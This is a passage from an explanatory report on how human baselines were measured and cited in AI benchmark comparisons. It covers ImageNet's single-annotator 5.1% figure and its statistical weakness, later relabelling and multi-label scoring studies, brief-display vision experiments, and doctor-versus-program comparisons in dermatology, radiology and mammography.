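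Each record came from combining the answers of six networks. On the validation images, the best single network had an error of 5.71% in He and colleagues' paper and 5.82% in Ioffe and Szegedy's, so neither network alone would have beaten A1.

The program's score was therefore pooled, like the ten workers' score in the face-matching test, while the human score came from one person. Combining networks is a sensible way to build a program, and GoogLeNet's winning entry had combined seven, but pooling might have helped people too. Karpathy guessed that a group of dedicated experts could reach 3% error, which would be a larger gain than either team got from combining its networks.

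### From one annotator to "humans"

Near the end of their results, He and colleagues wrote that the 5.1% figure came from one annotator, and described how that person had trained and taken the test. In their abstract, they called the same figure "human-level performance" without mentioning how many people it represented.

Later descriptions left out more of the detail. Ioffe and Szegedy cited the contest paper but did not describe the experiment, and they wrote that their program exceeded "the accuracy of human raters", in the plural. Microsoft's announcement, *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* (Eckel), said that the system had "eclipsed the abilities of people" to classify the contest's objects, and that "humans" had achieved an estimated 5.1% error in previous experiments. *Where have we been?*, a 2017 talk by Li and Deng, two of ImageNet's creators, included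 a slide that listed 6.8% for GoogLeNet and 5.1% for "Human" and linked to Karpathy's post.

None of these accounts mentions A2, whose error was 12.0%. All four repeat one person's score of 5.1%, so they are not independent evidence about people. The two research papers cite Russakovsky and colleagues for the human figure, Eckel was reporting on He and colleagues' paper, and Li and Deng cited Karpathy.

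### The authors' caveats and Karpathy's response

Kaiming He and colleagues warned that their result did not show machines to be better than people at recognising objects in general. They wrote that machines still made obvious errors on everyday objects, in cases that any person would find trivial, and gave the example of Pascal VOC, an older test with 20 common categories. They also wrote that their program struggled when recognition depended on context or knowledge of the scene.

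The model's accuracy varied widely between categories. It made no errors in 113 of the 1,000, but failed on 49% of the letter openers, 38% of the spotlights and 36% of the restaurants. It correctly identified a komondor and a coucal, which most people could name only as a dog and a bird. Its lead over A1 therefore depended partly on how many categories required specialist knowledge, as did the result of A1's comparison with GoogLeNet.

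Ioffe and Szegedy gave no such warning, although they too claimed only a result on ImageNet. Eckel's announcement quoted He and colleagues' caveat at length and added an example from Jian Sun, a co-author of the paper. Sun explained that people easily tell a sheep from a cow, which computers sometimes fail to do, but that computers are better at telling breeds of sheep apart. The announcement also referred to the "algorithm eclipsing human understanding", which goes far beyond what the test measured.

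In the note he added to his post on 14 February, Karpathy accepted that several programs had beaten "my 5.1% error" and said he was astonished at the speed of progress. But he described himself as only "one point" on a curve of error against effort, and conceded that a curve was less exciting than a single number. On this view, a program can outperform particular people, such as A1 or his less patient labmates, but not a single human score, because none exists.

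### Whether 4.94% was lower than 5.1%

The calculations that follow do not come from the papers, except where stated. They use the counts that Russakovsky and colleagues published. A1 got 76 of 1,500 images wrong, or 5.07%, so

standard error = √(0.0507 × 0.9493 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0057

or about 0.57 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%, which includes both 4.94% and 4.82%. The programs' scores are much more precise because they come from all 100,000 test images. For He and colleagues' program the interval extends only 0.13 points to either side.

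An error of 4.94% on 1,500 images would be about 74 mistakes, two fewer than A1 made. If A1 and the program were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the program's favour would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For Ioffe and Szegedy's program, the figure is about 33%. Neither result is good evidence that either program was more accurate than A1.

The gap is also small compared with the effects of ordinary engineering choices. In one of He and colleagues' tests, letting a network learn how to treat negative inputs cut its error by 0.23 points, more than the program's lead over A1.

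Even if A1 had labelled the whole test set, which would have taken about 208 eight-hour days at one image a minute, a lead of 0.13 points would have been too small to rule out chance. A paired test on the 1,500 images would have made better use of A1's work, but the teams could not run one themselves because the organisers kept the test labels secret and scored entries on their own server.

A1's interval of 4.0% to 6.2% accounts only for the choice of images, not the choice of person. A2 made 31 errors in 258 images, which gives an interval of about 8% to 16%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the choice of person mattered more than the choice of images.

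Two people are also too few to estimate an average. A1 and A2 had a mean error of 8.5%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the population average, calculated from two error rates this far apart, runs from zero to more than 50%.

### The 2014 comparison as a paired test

The evidence for the human lead over GoogLeNet in 2014 is stronger than Russakovsky and colleagues' statistics suggest, because they used an unpaired test. That test gave a 2.2% probability that a lead this large would arise by chance (a one-sided p-value of 0.022).

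A paired test uses only the 118 images on which the two differed, 72 that A1 alone got right and 46 that GoogLeNet alone got right:

z = (72 − 46) / √(72 + 46) ≈ 2.4

Here z is the lead divided by the amount of variation that chance would produce. A value of 2.4 corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.008, roughly a third of the published figure. (An exact calculation, without the approximation behind z, gives about 0.01.)

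The paired test gives a stronger result because A1 and GoogLeNet tended to fail on the same images. Both failed on 30 images, compared with about five if their errors had been unrelated. The paired 95% interval for A1's lead is about 0.3 to 3.2 percentage points. A1 was probably better than GoogLeNet, but the size of its lead is uncertain.

GoogLeNet alone was right on 24 of A2's images and A2 alone was right on 8, so the same test gives a z of about 2.8 and a one-sided p-value of about 0.002. The evidence that GoogLeNet beat A2 was somewhat stronger than the evidence that A1 beat GoogLeNet, and both were far stronger than the evidence that the February 2015 programs beat A1.

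### The case for the claim

He and colleagues still had good reasons to compare their result with A1's score. Russakovsky and colleagues had published the only human measurement on this test, and had themselves used A1's score to conclude that a trained person could outperform the best network. A1's score was also harder to beat than the other individual score in the same table, A2's 12.0%, which GoogLeNet had already beaten.

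The paper also let readers judge the claim by naming the source of the human figure, describing the annotator's training and the sample size, and limiting the claim to "this visual recognition challenge". Its main faults were not saying in the title or abstract, which more people read than the results, that the human figure came from one annotator, and treating a difference of about two images in 1,500 as surpassing human accuracy.

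Better programs soon removed the statistical doubt about whether machines could beat A1. The winning program in the 2015 contest had an error of 3.6%, according to the organisers' overview, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017). That is below A1's interval, and a lead that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The contest was due to take place in December, so the claim that a program could beat A1 at this task came about ten months before there was good evidence for it.

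If "human-level" means the level of a typical person, programs had probably passed it on this test well before the 2015 claim. The annotator A1 had practised far more than most people ever would, and everyone else whose score is known did worse.

### When programs passed people

The year machines overtook humans on ImageNet depends on whose score represents humans. The table compares several human scores, including Karpathy's two estimates, with the error rates Park and colleagues charted for each year's contest winner.

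| Human score | Top-5 error | First contest winner with a lower error |
|---|---|---|
| Median of AI Impacts' five volunteers | 19% | 2012 (16%) |
| A2 | 12.0% | 2013 (11.7%) |
| Best of the five volunteers | 11% | 2014 (6.7%) |
| A1 | 5.1% | 2015 (3.6%) |
| Karpathy's estimate for a group of experts | 3% | 2017 (2.3%), after about 3% in 2016 |
| Either A1 or A2 correct | 2.4% | 2017 (2.3%) |
| Karpathy's optimistic lower bound | 2% | none by 2017, the last contest |

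The dates run from 2012 to at least 2017, and some are less certain than they look in the table. The 2013 winner beat A2 by only 0.3 points, well within the uncertainty of A2's score, so the first model to beat A2 convincingly was GoogLeNet in 2014.

The evidence that machines passed the 2.4% human error rate in 2017 is even weaker. In ImageNet's official results, the winner's error was 2.25% and the runner-up's was 2.48%, so only the winner beat the human figure. That figure also rests on only five failures and on a generous rule that counted an answer as correct if either person got it right.

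AI Impacts measured how long machines took to cross the range of human ability, using the volunteers' median score as the beginner level and A1's score as the trained level. By its count, programs took more than 14 years to reach the beginner level, starting from an early image-recognition network in 1998, and only three more years, from 2012 to 2015, to pass the trained level.

For the second crossing, AI Impacts cited a later network by He and colleagues, with an error of 4.49%, instead of the February result of 4.94%. Both results date from 2015, so the choice does not change the three-year interval. The later result is a better match for A1 because it came from a single network, although the researchers measured it on the validation images and A1 labelled test images.

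The three-year figure depends much more on which people are chosen. With A2 as the trained person, the crossing would have taken one year, and with the 2.4% figure it would have taken five. AI Impacts acknowledged part of this problem, noting that few people practise sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories, so nobody knows how well a highly talented and trained person would do. It still labelled the point where programs passed A1 "superhuman level".

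Changing how answers are scored can also change when machines are judged to have matched human accuracy. Shankar and colleagues tested five trained people using labels that allowed more than one correct answer, and only models from 2020 matched the best of the five.

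## 2018 to 2022: ImageNet measured again with more people and better scoring

When Shankar and colleagues began a new comparison in November 2018, the usual human score for ImageNet came from one annotator, and the usual scoring accepted only one label per image. In the new comparison, five of the paper's six authors took the test, identified as Human A to Human E, and the scoring accepted any correct label for an image.

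### Three ways to mark the same answer

Top-1 accuracy is too strict for photographs that contain several objects. One ImageNet photograph shows a groom, a gown and a bow tie in front of a fence, but its recorded label is "picket fence", so the answer "gown" is marked wrong. Top-5 accuracy accepts five answers per photograph, so someone who lists "gown" first still gets credit if "picket fence" is also on the list. But it is too lenient when categories are similar. Someone who cannot tell ImageNet's five categories of turtle apart can list all five and be marked correct on every turtle.

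Multi-label accuracy allows one guess and counts it as correct if it matches any label that reviewers accept. Checking 40,683 images against all 1,000 categories would have taken about 40 million decisions. Shankar and colleagues instead collected the first guesses of 72 networks published between 2012 and 2018, which gave 182,597 different combinations of image and label. A, B and C spent three months marking each one correct or incorrect.

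They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the images from the validation set. Many of these images show several objects. In others, the categories overlap. For example, an African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", which ImageNet defines as any animal with visible tusks. A few images are impossible to label with certainty, such as one of a shore that could belong to a lake or a sea.

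The median network's multi-label accuracy was 8.9 points higher than its top-1 accuracy and 7.4 points lower than its top-5 accuracy. The networks stayed in nearly the same order, so top-1 accuracy works well enough for ranking.

Scoring against a single recorded label works less well for comparing programs with people, because a program can learn which of several true labels the organisers tended to record. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of desktop computers, which usually appear with a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the true labels at random would match the recorded label on about 30% of these images, while two leading networks matched it on 71%. A person who has not studied thousands of the organisers' labels does not have this advantage.

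### Preparing the five labellers

The training addressed the main sources of human error in the 2014 test: confusing similar animals, overlooking categories and having too few example pictures. All five labellers practised on 3,000 validation images that were not in the test. They did extra exercises with immediate feedback on dogs, monkeys, insects and other difficult groups, and went over each other's answers together. They also wrote a 400-page guide with detailed entries for 431 categories, and asked a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience about the hardest breeds. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 example photographs per category, compared with 13 in 2014.

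A, B and C had already seen every test image while reviewing the networks' guesses. They then did not look at the images for six months, to reduce the risk of remembering the answers. The team also added D and E, who had never seen the test images. Memory does not seem to have helped much, since D and E averaged 96.5% on the validation images, compared with 94.3% for A, B and C.

Over 28 days, each person labelled 2,000 images, half from the validation set and half from a newer collection. The median time was 26 seconds per image and 36 hours for the whole task. At 26 seconds each, the images would have taken about 14 hours, so a minority of hard images took most of the time. A single image could take up to 40 minutes.

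The reviewers then graded human answers that no network had given. Participants could not look up their own answers during this review, and the team mixed in network guesses so that the reviewers would not see only human ones. They added labels to 531 images and changed the labels of 239.

Even with these precautions, the five people who took the test had also written the guide and decided which answers were correct. If all five misunderstood a category in the same way, their wrong answers would count as right. The networks had a similar advantage under the old scoring, because the organisers had produced the training labels and the test labels in the same way.

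### How the people and the networks scored

The table gives multi-label accuracy for the five people, the best network and ResNet-50, a widely used older network. The best network was trained on a billion Instagram images.

| Performer | Validation images | New images | Objects, validation | Objects, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% | 98.8% | 97.0% |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
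| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 95.0% | 89.1% |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% | 98.3% | 97.8% |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 97.0% | 96.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 72.8% |

On the validation images, the best network scored almost the same as the five people's average of 95.2%, beating two of them and losing to three. All five people were 3 to 9 points more accurate than the networks of early 2015, when researchers first claimed to have surpassed human accuracy. The new scores do not directly contradict that claim, which used top-5 error, but the lenient top-5 rule may have hidden a large human lead.

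The evidence that the best human beat the best network is weaker. Labeler E made 27 errors on 1,000 images and the network made 45, a difference with a p-value of 0.037 in a paired test. But E was the highest scorer of five people. If all five had been exactly as accurate as the network, there would be about a 17% chance that at least one of them would differ from it by this much, treating the comparisons as independent. The abstract reasonably describes the latest models as "on par with our best human labeler".

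A made three times as many errors as E, even after the same training. Still, the five scores give a 95% confidence interval of about 2.3% to 7.4% for the average error rate of people like these, which is far narrower than the interval from the two annotators in 2014.

The five participants were a narrow group of machine-learning researchers who had designed the study, trained for two months and had a professional interest in the result. They said the size of the task made it hard to recruit anyone else. Typical people would almost certainly do worse, as AI Impacts' untrained volunteers did on the easier top-5 rule. Shankar and colleagues expected longer training to raise the five participants' scores, so those scores are not an upper limit on human performance.

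### Dogs and objects

People did best on the 590 categories of objects. C got 99.1% of these validation images right and the other four got 97.0% to 98.8%, while the best network got 95.0%. Removing the 118 dog categories from the whole test raised the human average by 1.9 points and the best network's score by only 0.6.

The hardest images for people also differed from the hardest for networks. All five people failed on ten images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks failed on 27, of which 19 showed objects, including a cup, a nail and a spotlight. Only two images, both of dogs, were in both groups. Shankar and colleagues recommended reporting separate scores for dogs, other animals and objects, since a single average hides these differences.

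### New photographs from the same recipe

The newer images came from ImageNetV2, a test set that Recht and colleagues had built by following the original collection process as closely as they could. Top-1 accuracy was about 11 points lower on it than on the original set, even for the best networks. The new photographs might have been harder for people as well as networks, or the networks might have depended on features of the original set that the new one lacked.

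The human scores help to separate these explanations. Four people scored 0.7 to 0.9 points lower on the new images, and the fifth, C, scored 0.5 points higher. The networks scored 5 to 8 points lower under the same multi-label scoring. Each person's change has a standard error of roughly 1 point, so one person's result could not rule out a modest fall, but the five results together make a fall as large as the networks' very unlikely for this group.

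Beyer and colleagues cite later work that traced the networks' fall in accuracy to a statistical bias in how the new images were selected. The human results are compatible with that explanation, since a small change in selection could affect networks far more than people. Training on 1,000 times more data did not eliminate the fall, so a network that matched people on the original images could still do much worse than them on new ones.

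### Errors in the recorded labels

While Shankar and colleagues were reviewing part of the validation set, Beyer and colleagues relabelled all 50,000 images. They took candidate labels from six networks, chosen because their combined suggestions covered 97% of the labels that five experts had accepted on a sample of 256 images. They kept the original label when all six networks predicted it. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five crowd workers judged up to eight candidates at a time. Seeing the candidates together made mistakes easier to spot, since "passenger car" can look like a plausible label until "school bus" appears beside it.

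They then scored the original labels as if they were another contestant's answers. The original labels agreed with the new ones on 90.02% of the images that had any accepted label. Two networks did slightly better, at 90.55% and 90.54%, even though they were trained on the original kind of label. A disagreement between a leading network and the recorded label was therefore no longer good evidence that the network was wrong.

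Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for label errors in ten widely used test sets. An algorithm used a network's confidence in each possible label to flag 5,440 ImageNet images as possibly mislabelled. Five Mechanical Turk workers reviewed each image, and the researchers counted the label as wrong if fewer than three thought it fitted. This confirmed 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. The average error rate across the ten test sets was at least 3.3%.

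The ImageNet figure could be too low because nobody checked the images that the algorithm did not flag, or too high because most crowd workers cannot identify a rare snake. The workers agreed on a clear replacement for only 1,428 of the 2,916 labels and reached no majority on another 598. Russakovsky and colleagues had found only five wrong labels in 1,500 images, so the estimate depends heavily on who checks and what they count as an error.

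If 5.83% of labels are wrong, someone who identified every image correctly would have a top-1 accuracy of about 94%. A program could score higher only by reproducing some of the wrong labels.

### Model scores after 2020

By 2022 networks had passed the best human score from the 2020 study. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes that a large Google network had made on the 20,000 validation images with multi-label annotations. A panel of five reviewers decided that 298 were not clear mistakes, because either the network was right or the image or label was too doubtful to judge. In one case they recognised a landmark bridge behind a yellow car, looked up that city's taxis and concluded that the network's answer, "taxi cab", was correct.

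The panel then rescored the 1,000 validation images that E had labelled. E got 97.4% right, the Google network 97.8% and a second network, Greedy Soups, 98.6%. The Google network's lead over E is four images, which is no evidence that it is more accurate. Greedy Soups made about 14 errors to E's 26, which is stronger but still borderline evidence of greater accuracy. The review also slightly favoured the networks, because the panel re-examined the images the networks had got wrong but not those E had got wrong.

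On objects, E scored 99.0% and Greedy Soups 98.8%, a difference of about one image, but both networks clearly beat E on animals. Although the Google network had a higher average than the best human labeller, about 40% of its remaining mistakes were "major", meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. It could, for example, confuse dough with a jigsaw puzzle.

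Progress on the original score has since almost stopped. In 2022, Vasudevan and colleagues listed a network with 91.0% top-1 accuracy. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) compared networks and reported a highest score of 91.3%, from one called EVA-02. A test is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates the best models, as has happened here. Volkov and colleagues also relabelled the whole validation set and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, which is far more than the differences in accuracy between leading networks.

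The new labels hardly changed EVA-02's score but raised the score of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose OpenAI model, from 72.5% to 77.6%. Networks trained on ImageNet have learned some of the organisers' labelling habits, including their mistakes. On images whose single correct label differed from the original, GPT-5.4 was right 46% of the time and EVA-02 36%.

Models now also help to label the test images. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, showed trained annotators images on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had disagreed with their labels, without revealing which answer came from the model. In about half the cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own. This probably improves the labels, but Kisel, Volkov and colleagues warn that a test labelled by models may reward agreement with those models. A human baseline measured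 against such labels would have the same weakness.

### A fifth of a second to look

Shankar and colleagues gave people as much time as they wanted, whereas vision scientists at the University of Tübingen and their colleagues set short time limits. In each trial of *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), the participant looked at a square for 300 milliseconds, then saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The participant had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 everyday categories, such as dog or chair.

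The researchers limited the viewing time because most image networks of the period were feedforward, which means information passes through their layers once, in one direction. A brain also sends signals back to earlier stages of processing, and a person can look again. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) explains that the brief display and the noise reduce this feedback as far as an experiment can. Because the 16 categories were broad, participants did not need to know dog breeds.

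"Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks" (2018) compared people with three networks on twelve kinds of image distortion, in 82,880 trials. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed, but people did better on every other kind, including blur, rotation and added noise. Networks trained on one kind of distortion could beat people on that kind and still fail on another. One network trained on images with scattered black and white pixels did no better than guessing when the noise was grey, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to a person.

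The result had changed by 2021, when Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered images for *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. The best models beat the human score on most of the sets. The researchers were careful to call this score "human feedforward performance". Shankar and colleagues' labellers typically looked at each image for 130 times as long as the people in the 2021 study, so the result does not show that the models would have beaten people with more time.

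Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether people and models failed on the same images. Two performers who are each 95% accurate must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never make the same mistake, so they used a measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here agreement means that both were right or both were wrong. An error consistency of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means that they failed on exactly the same images. In the 2014 test, for example, A1 and GoogLeNet were both right or both wrong on 92.1% of their images. Chance would have produced 88.8%, so their error consistency was about 0.30. Even some of that agreement probably came from crowded photographs and wrong labels, which lowered both scores.

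In the 2021 experiments, most models made errors similar to each other's but different from people's. *LAION-C* (2025), a harder test built for newer models, found values between 0 and 0.4 for people and models. Replacing a person with an equally accurate model can therefore change which images are misclassified.

### Performance and competence

The purpose of the comparison determines whether a fifth of a second is fair. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics and psychology between competence, which is what a system knows or is able to do, and performance, which is how it behaves on a particular occasion. A baby who drops a toy may still know that objects fall, because poor motor control can explain the behaviour. Psychologists therefore test babies by measuring how long they look at objects that seem to float, which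 requires no skill with their hands.

Firestone proposed three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can give machines human limits, such as blurred vision. They can give people machine limits, such as brief displays or a fixed list of answers. Or they can give each a version of the task that suits it. In one experiment, people chose labels for patterns that networks had confidently named but that looked meaningless to people. Given the network's label, such as "crossword puzzle", and a few alternatives, people tended to pick the network's label more often than chance would predict. Some of the apparent difference between people and networks had come from forcing only the networks to choose from a list.

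On this view, an annotator who knows what a kelpie is but overlooks it on a list of 1,000 names has a performance problem. Shankar and colleagues reduced such problems with training, a guide and more examples, while the Tübingen experiments deliberately imposed a machine's limitation on people. The first approach is better for measuring how accurately people can label photographs, and the second for studying whether the early stages of human vision work like a network. Neither measures how well an untrained person would do the same job under ordinary working conditions.

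Critics can also judge machines by an inflated idea of human competence, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against. Researchers could make that mistake by treating Human E's score as typical.

It is also hard to tell when a comparison has removed every superficial obstacle. Firestone's main example of a deep difference was a study in which nine networks could barely learn to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task that people find trivial. A year later, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reported in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* that a standard feedforward network, first trained on ImageNet, could learn these tasks to high accuracy from 28,000 examples. They pointed out that the adults in such comparisons also bring a lifetime of visual experience. The network still needed far more examples than people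 do, but the earlier failures had not shown that such networks couldn't learn the task.

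## 2017 to 2026: doctors as the baseline in medical imaging

In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) took a network trained to recognise objects in ImageNet photographs, retrained it on about 129,000 images of skin disease, and compared it with dermatologists. Unlike the ImageNet annotators, the dermatologists did a version of the task for a living, and an error in their normal work could leave a cancer untreated.

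### Skin cancer: biopsy or reassurance

All the dermatologists held the standard US specialist qualification. They saw a single image of each growth and chose between two actions, which were to biopsy or treat the growth, or to reassure the patient. Esteva and colleagues ran three tests:

| Test | Dermatologists | Cancers | Harmless growths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma, photographs | 25 | 65 | 70 |
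| Melanoma, photographs | 22 | 33 | 97 |
| Melanoma, images from a dermoscope (a skin magnifier) | 21 | 71 | 40 |

The ground truth came from biopsies, in which a pathologist examines tissue from the growth. This is stronger than ImageNet's labels because it uses information that neither the dermatologists nor the network had. In a separate check, the network beat two dermatologists at sorting images into three broad groups, by 72% to 66%. Esteva and colleagues called that result inconclusive because many of the labels were only other dermatologists' opinions.

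The choice between biopsy and reassurance is realistic, but it complicates the scoring. A dermatologist who thinks a mole has a 20% chance of being melanoma may sensibly order a biopsy, and the test counts this as an error if the mole is harmless. Esteva and colleagues therefore reported two rates:

sensitivity = (cancers correctly identified) / (all cancers shown)

specificity = (harmless growths correctly identified) / (all harmless growths shown)

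A more cautious dermatologist has a higher sensitivity and a lower specificity. The network produced a probability of cancer for each image, so the researchers could vary the cut-off for recommending a biopsy and plot the network's sensitivity and specificity at each cut-off as a curve. Most dermatologists' results fell below this curve. For each of them, there was a cut-off at which the network would have matched their result on one rate and done better on the other.

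The researchers also reported that the network outperformed the dermatologists' average, which is weaker evidence. If one dermatologist has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 60%, and another has 70% and 98%, their averages are 84% and 79%. A network whose curve passes through both results only matches each dermatologist, but it would still beat their average because such curves bulge outwards between any two points.

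Esteva and colleagues justified the number of test images by the standards of the ImageNet contest, which used 50 to 100 images per category. But the contest averaged its results over 1,000 categories, while each dermatologist's sensitivity to melanoma in photographs depended on 33 images. If a dermatologist caught 30 of the 33, the 95% confidence interval for their sensitivity would be about 76% to 97%.

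### Chest X-rays: radiologists as the answer key

For many findings on a chest X-ray, no simple test can confirm the diagnosis the way a biopsy can, so researchers often use radiologists' opinions as the ground truth. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) tested how well nine radiologists and a program called CheXNeXt could detect 14 findings, such as pneumonia, on 420 X-rays. Six of the radiologists were fully qualified and three were senior trainees. Three other radiologists, all chest specialists, labelled the same images independently, and their majority vote was treated as the correct answer.

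The researchers compared the radiologists and the program by area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a performer rates a random X-ray with a given finding above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The radiologists gave only yes-or-no answers, so the researchers had to estimate a curve for them as a group. The radiologists did significantly better on three findings and the program on one, while the difference on the other ten was not significant.

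The abstract describes this as "radiologist-level performance" on 11 findings, but a statistically insignificant difference can still be large. For fibrosis (scarring of the lung), the radiologists' AUC was 0.897 and the program's was 0.806. The interval for the gap ran from a lead of 0.20 for the radiologists to a lead of 0.02 for the program, so a test with more X-rays might well have shown a significant lead for the radiologists.

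Another gap came mostly from terminology. The fully qualified radiologists identified only 49.5% of lung masses, compared with 75.4% for the program. They had often seen the growth but called it a nodule, the term for a smaller one. When the researchers merged the two categories, the radiologists scored 66.7% and the program 72.3%. ImageNet's annotators had lost points in a similar way when they gave a reasonable name that was not the recorded label.

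The panel of three specialists saw the same X-rays as the participants, without other scans or laboratory results. If the panel mistook a harmless shadow for pneumonia, anyone who read it correctly lost credit. The test therefore measured agreement with the panel, and could not have shown that a program or a doctor was more accurate than the panel.

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by the same group, marked each of four radiologists against the other three and the program, and marked the program against all four, instead of using a separate panel. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of pneumonia cases found with the share of pneumonia diagnoses that were right. The program scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, although the best of them scored 0.442. *Pneumonia Detection on Chest X-Rays Derived from a U-Net Segmentation Model* (2026)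 attributes the low scores on both sides to how ambiguous pneumonia looks on an X-ray.

The paper claimed a level "exceeding practicing radiologists", but its scoring could favour a program that had learned to give the majority opinion. Such a program would tend to agree with each radiologist more often than the radiologists agree with each other, even if it were no better at identifying which patients have pneumonia.

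### What the doctors went without

The nine radiologists compared with CheXNeXt had no patient histories, earlier X-rays or side views. Rajpurkar and colleagues cited evidence that history and earlier images improve radiologists' accuracy. A cloudy patch on the lung, for example, is more likely to be pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a cough. The researchers also cited evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses require the side view. They did not tell the radiologists how common each disease was among the images, which they showed at about half the usual resolution.

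The radiologists' task was also unusual. They took four hours on average to check 420 X-rays for 14 findings, or about 34 seconds per image. They had to record every finding, including minor ones they might leave out of a normal report.

The program did not have the missing information either, and it saw the images at an even lower resolution. But withholding a patient's history handicapped only the doctors, because the program could not have used it. Firestone described this approach as giving people a machine's limits. It is a fair way to compare how well doctors and programs read isolated images, but it probably underestimates how well doctors diagnose patients.

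Haenssle and colleagues tested 58 dermatologists with and without clinical information, in an experiment described in *Machine Learning and Its Application in Skin Cancer*. With only a dermoscope image, the dermatologists had a median sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 71.3%. Adding clinical information and photographs of the patient raised these to 88.9% and 75.7%, though only the gain in specificity was statistically significant. The network's specificity was still significantly higher than theirs, so the missing information accounted for only part of its lead.

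Doctors in these tests also worked without colleagues. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) used the majority vote of five radiologists as the ground truth for 500 chest X-ray examinations and tested three other radiologists against it. The program did better than each of them individually on three of the five findings, but it did not beat their majority vote. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant. Even so, a program that beats radiologists working alone may not beat two or three hospital radiologists discussing a difficult case together.

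### The 2019 review

By 2019 there were enough comparisons to combine. In *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases*, Liu and colleagues (2019) searched 31,587 records and found 82 studies that met their criteria. Only 25 tested the program on an outside sample, separate from the data used to develop it. This matters because a program can learn quirks of one hospital's images that do not help elsewhere. Only 14 of the 25 compared the program with health professionals on the same outside sample.

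In those 14 studies, the programs had a pooled sensitivity of 87.0% and a pooled specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the professionals. Liu and colleagues concluded that the two were equivalent. But the confidence interval for the professionals' sensitivity ran from 79.9% to 91.0%, so either side could have a modest advantage. The reviewers also used the most accurate result from each study, which probably makes both sets of scores higher than usual. A pooled figure for many diseases cannot show whether a program matches doctors on any one of them.

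A second review, *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020), examined how 81 studies compared programs with clinicians. The median number of experts per study was four, and only six studies took place in a working clinic. The abstracts of 61 studies stated that the program did at least as well as clinicians.

When so few doctors are tested, the baseline depends heavily on who they are. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians* includes a skin cancer test by Tschandl and colleagues with 95 participants. Participants with more than ten years' experience had an AUC of 0.741, compared with 0.655 for those with less than three years. Small groups remain common. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis*, a 2026 review of programs that detect tears in the body's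 main artery, found only four studies that compared the programs with clinicians, and those studies included 13 clinicians in total.

Nagendran and colleagues also described a randomised trial in which an AI system for diagnosing cataracts in children did worse in a working clinic than in an earlier non-randomised test. Its diagnostic accuracy was 87%, down from 98%, and its treatment recommendations were right 71% of the time, down from 93%. Senior consultants scored 99% on diagnosis and 97% on treatment.

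### The Swedish mammography trial

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of radiologists using AI in routine breast screening. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays without AI, which is the standard procedure. In the other group, an AI program determined whether one or two radiologists should read the X-rays and helped them detect cancers.

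| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. They include many cancers that radiologists missed. The ground truth therefore came partly from following the women over time, and didn't require a panel of radiologists to agree on what the original images showed.

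The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not (p = 0.41). The confidence interval for that change ran from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. Interval cancers are so rare that even a trial of this size recorded only about 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, and it narrowly did so.

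The published rates imply that radiologists found about 340 cancers at screening with AI and about 260 without it. That is a difference of nearly 80, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. Many of the additional cancers might otherwise have been found at the next screening. Others might have grown too slowly ever to harm the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The higher sensitivity is good evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers, but it does not show how many women benefited.

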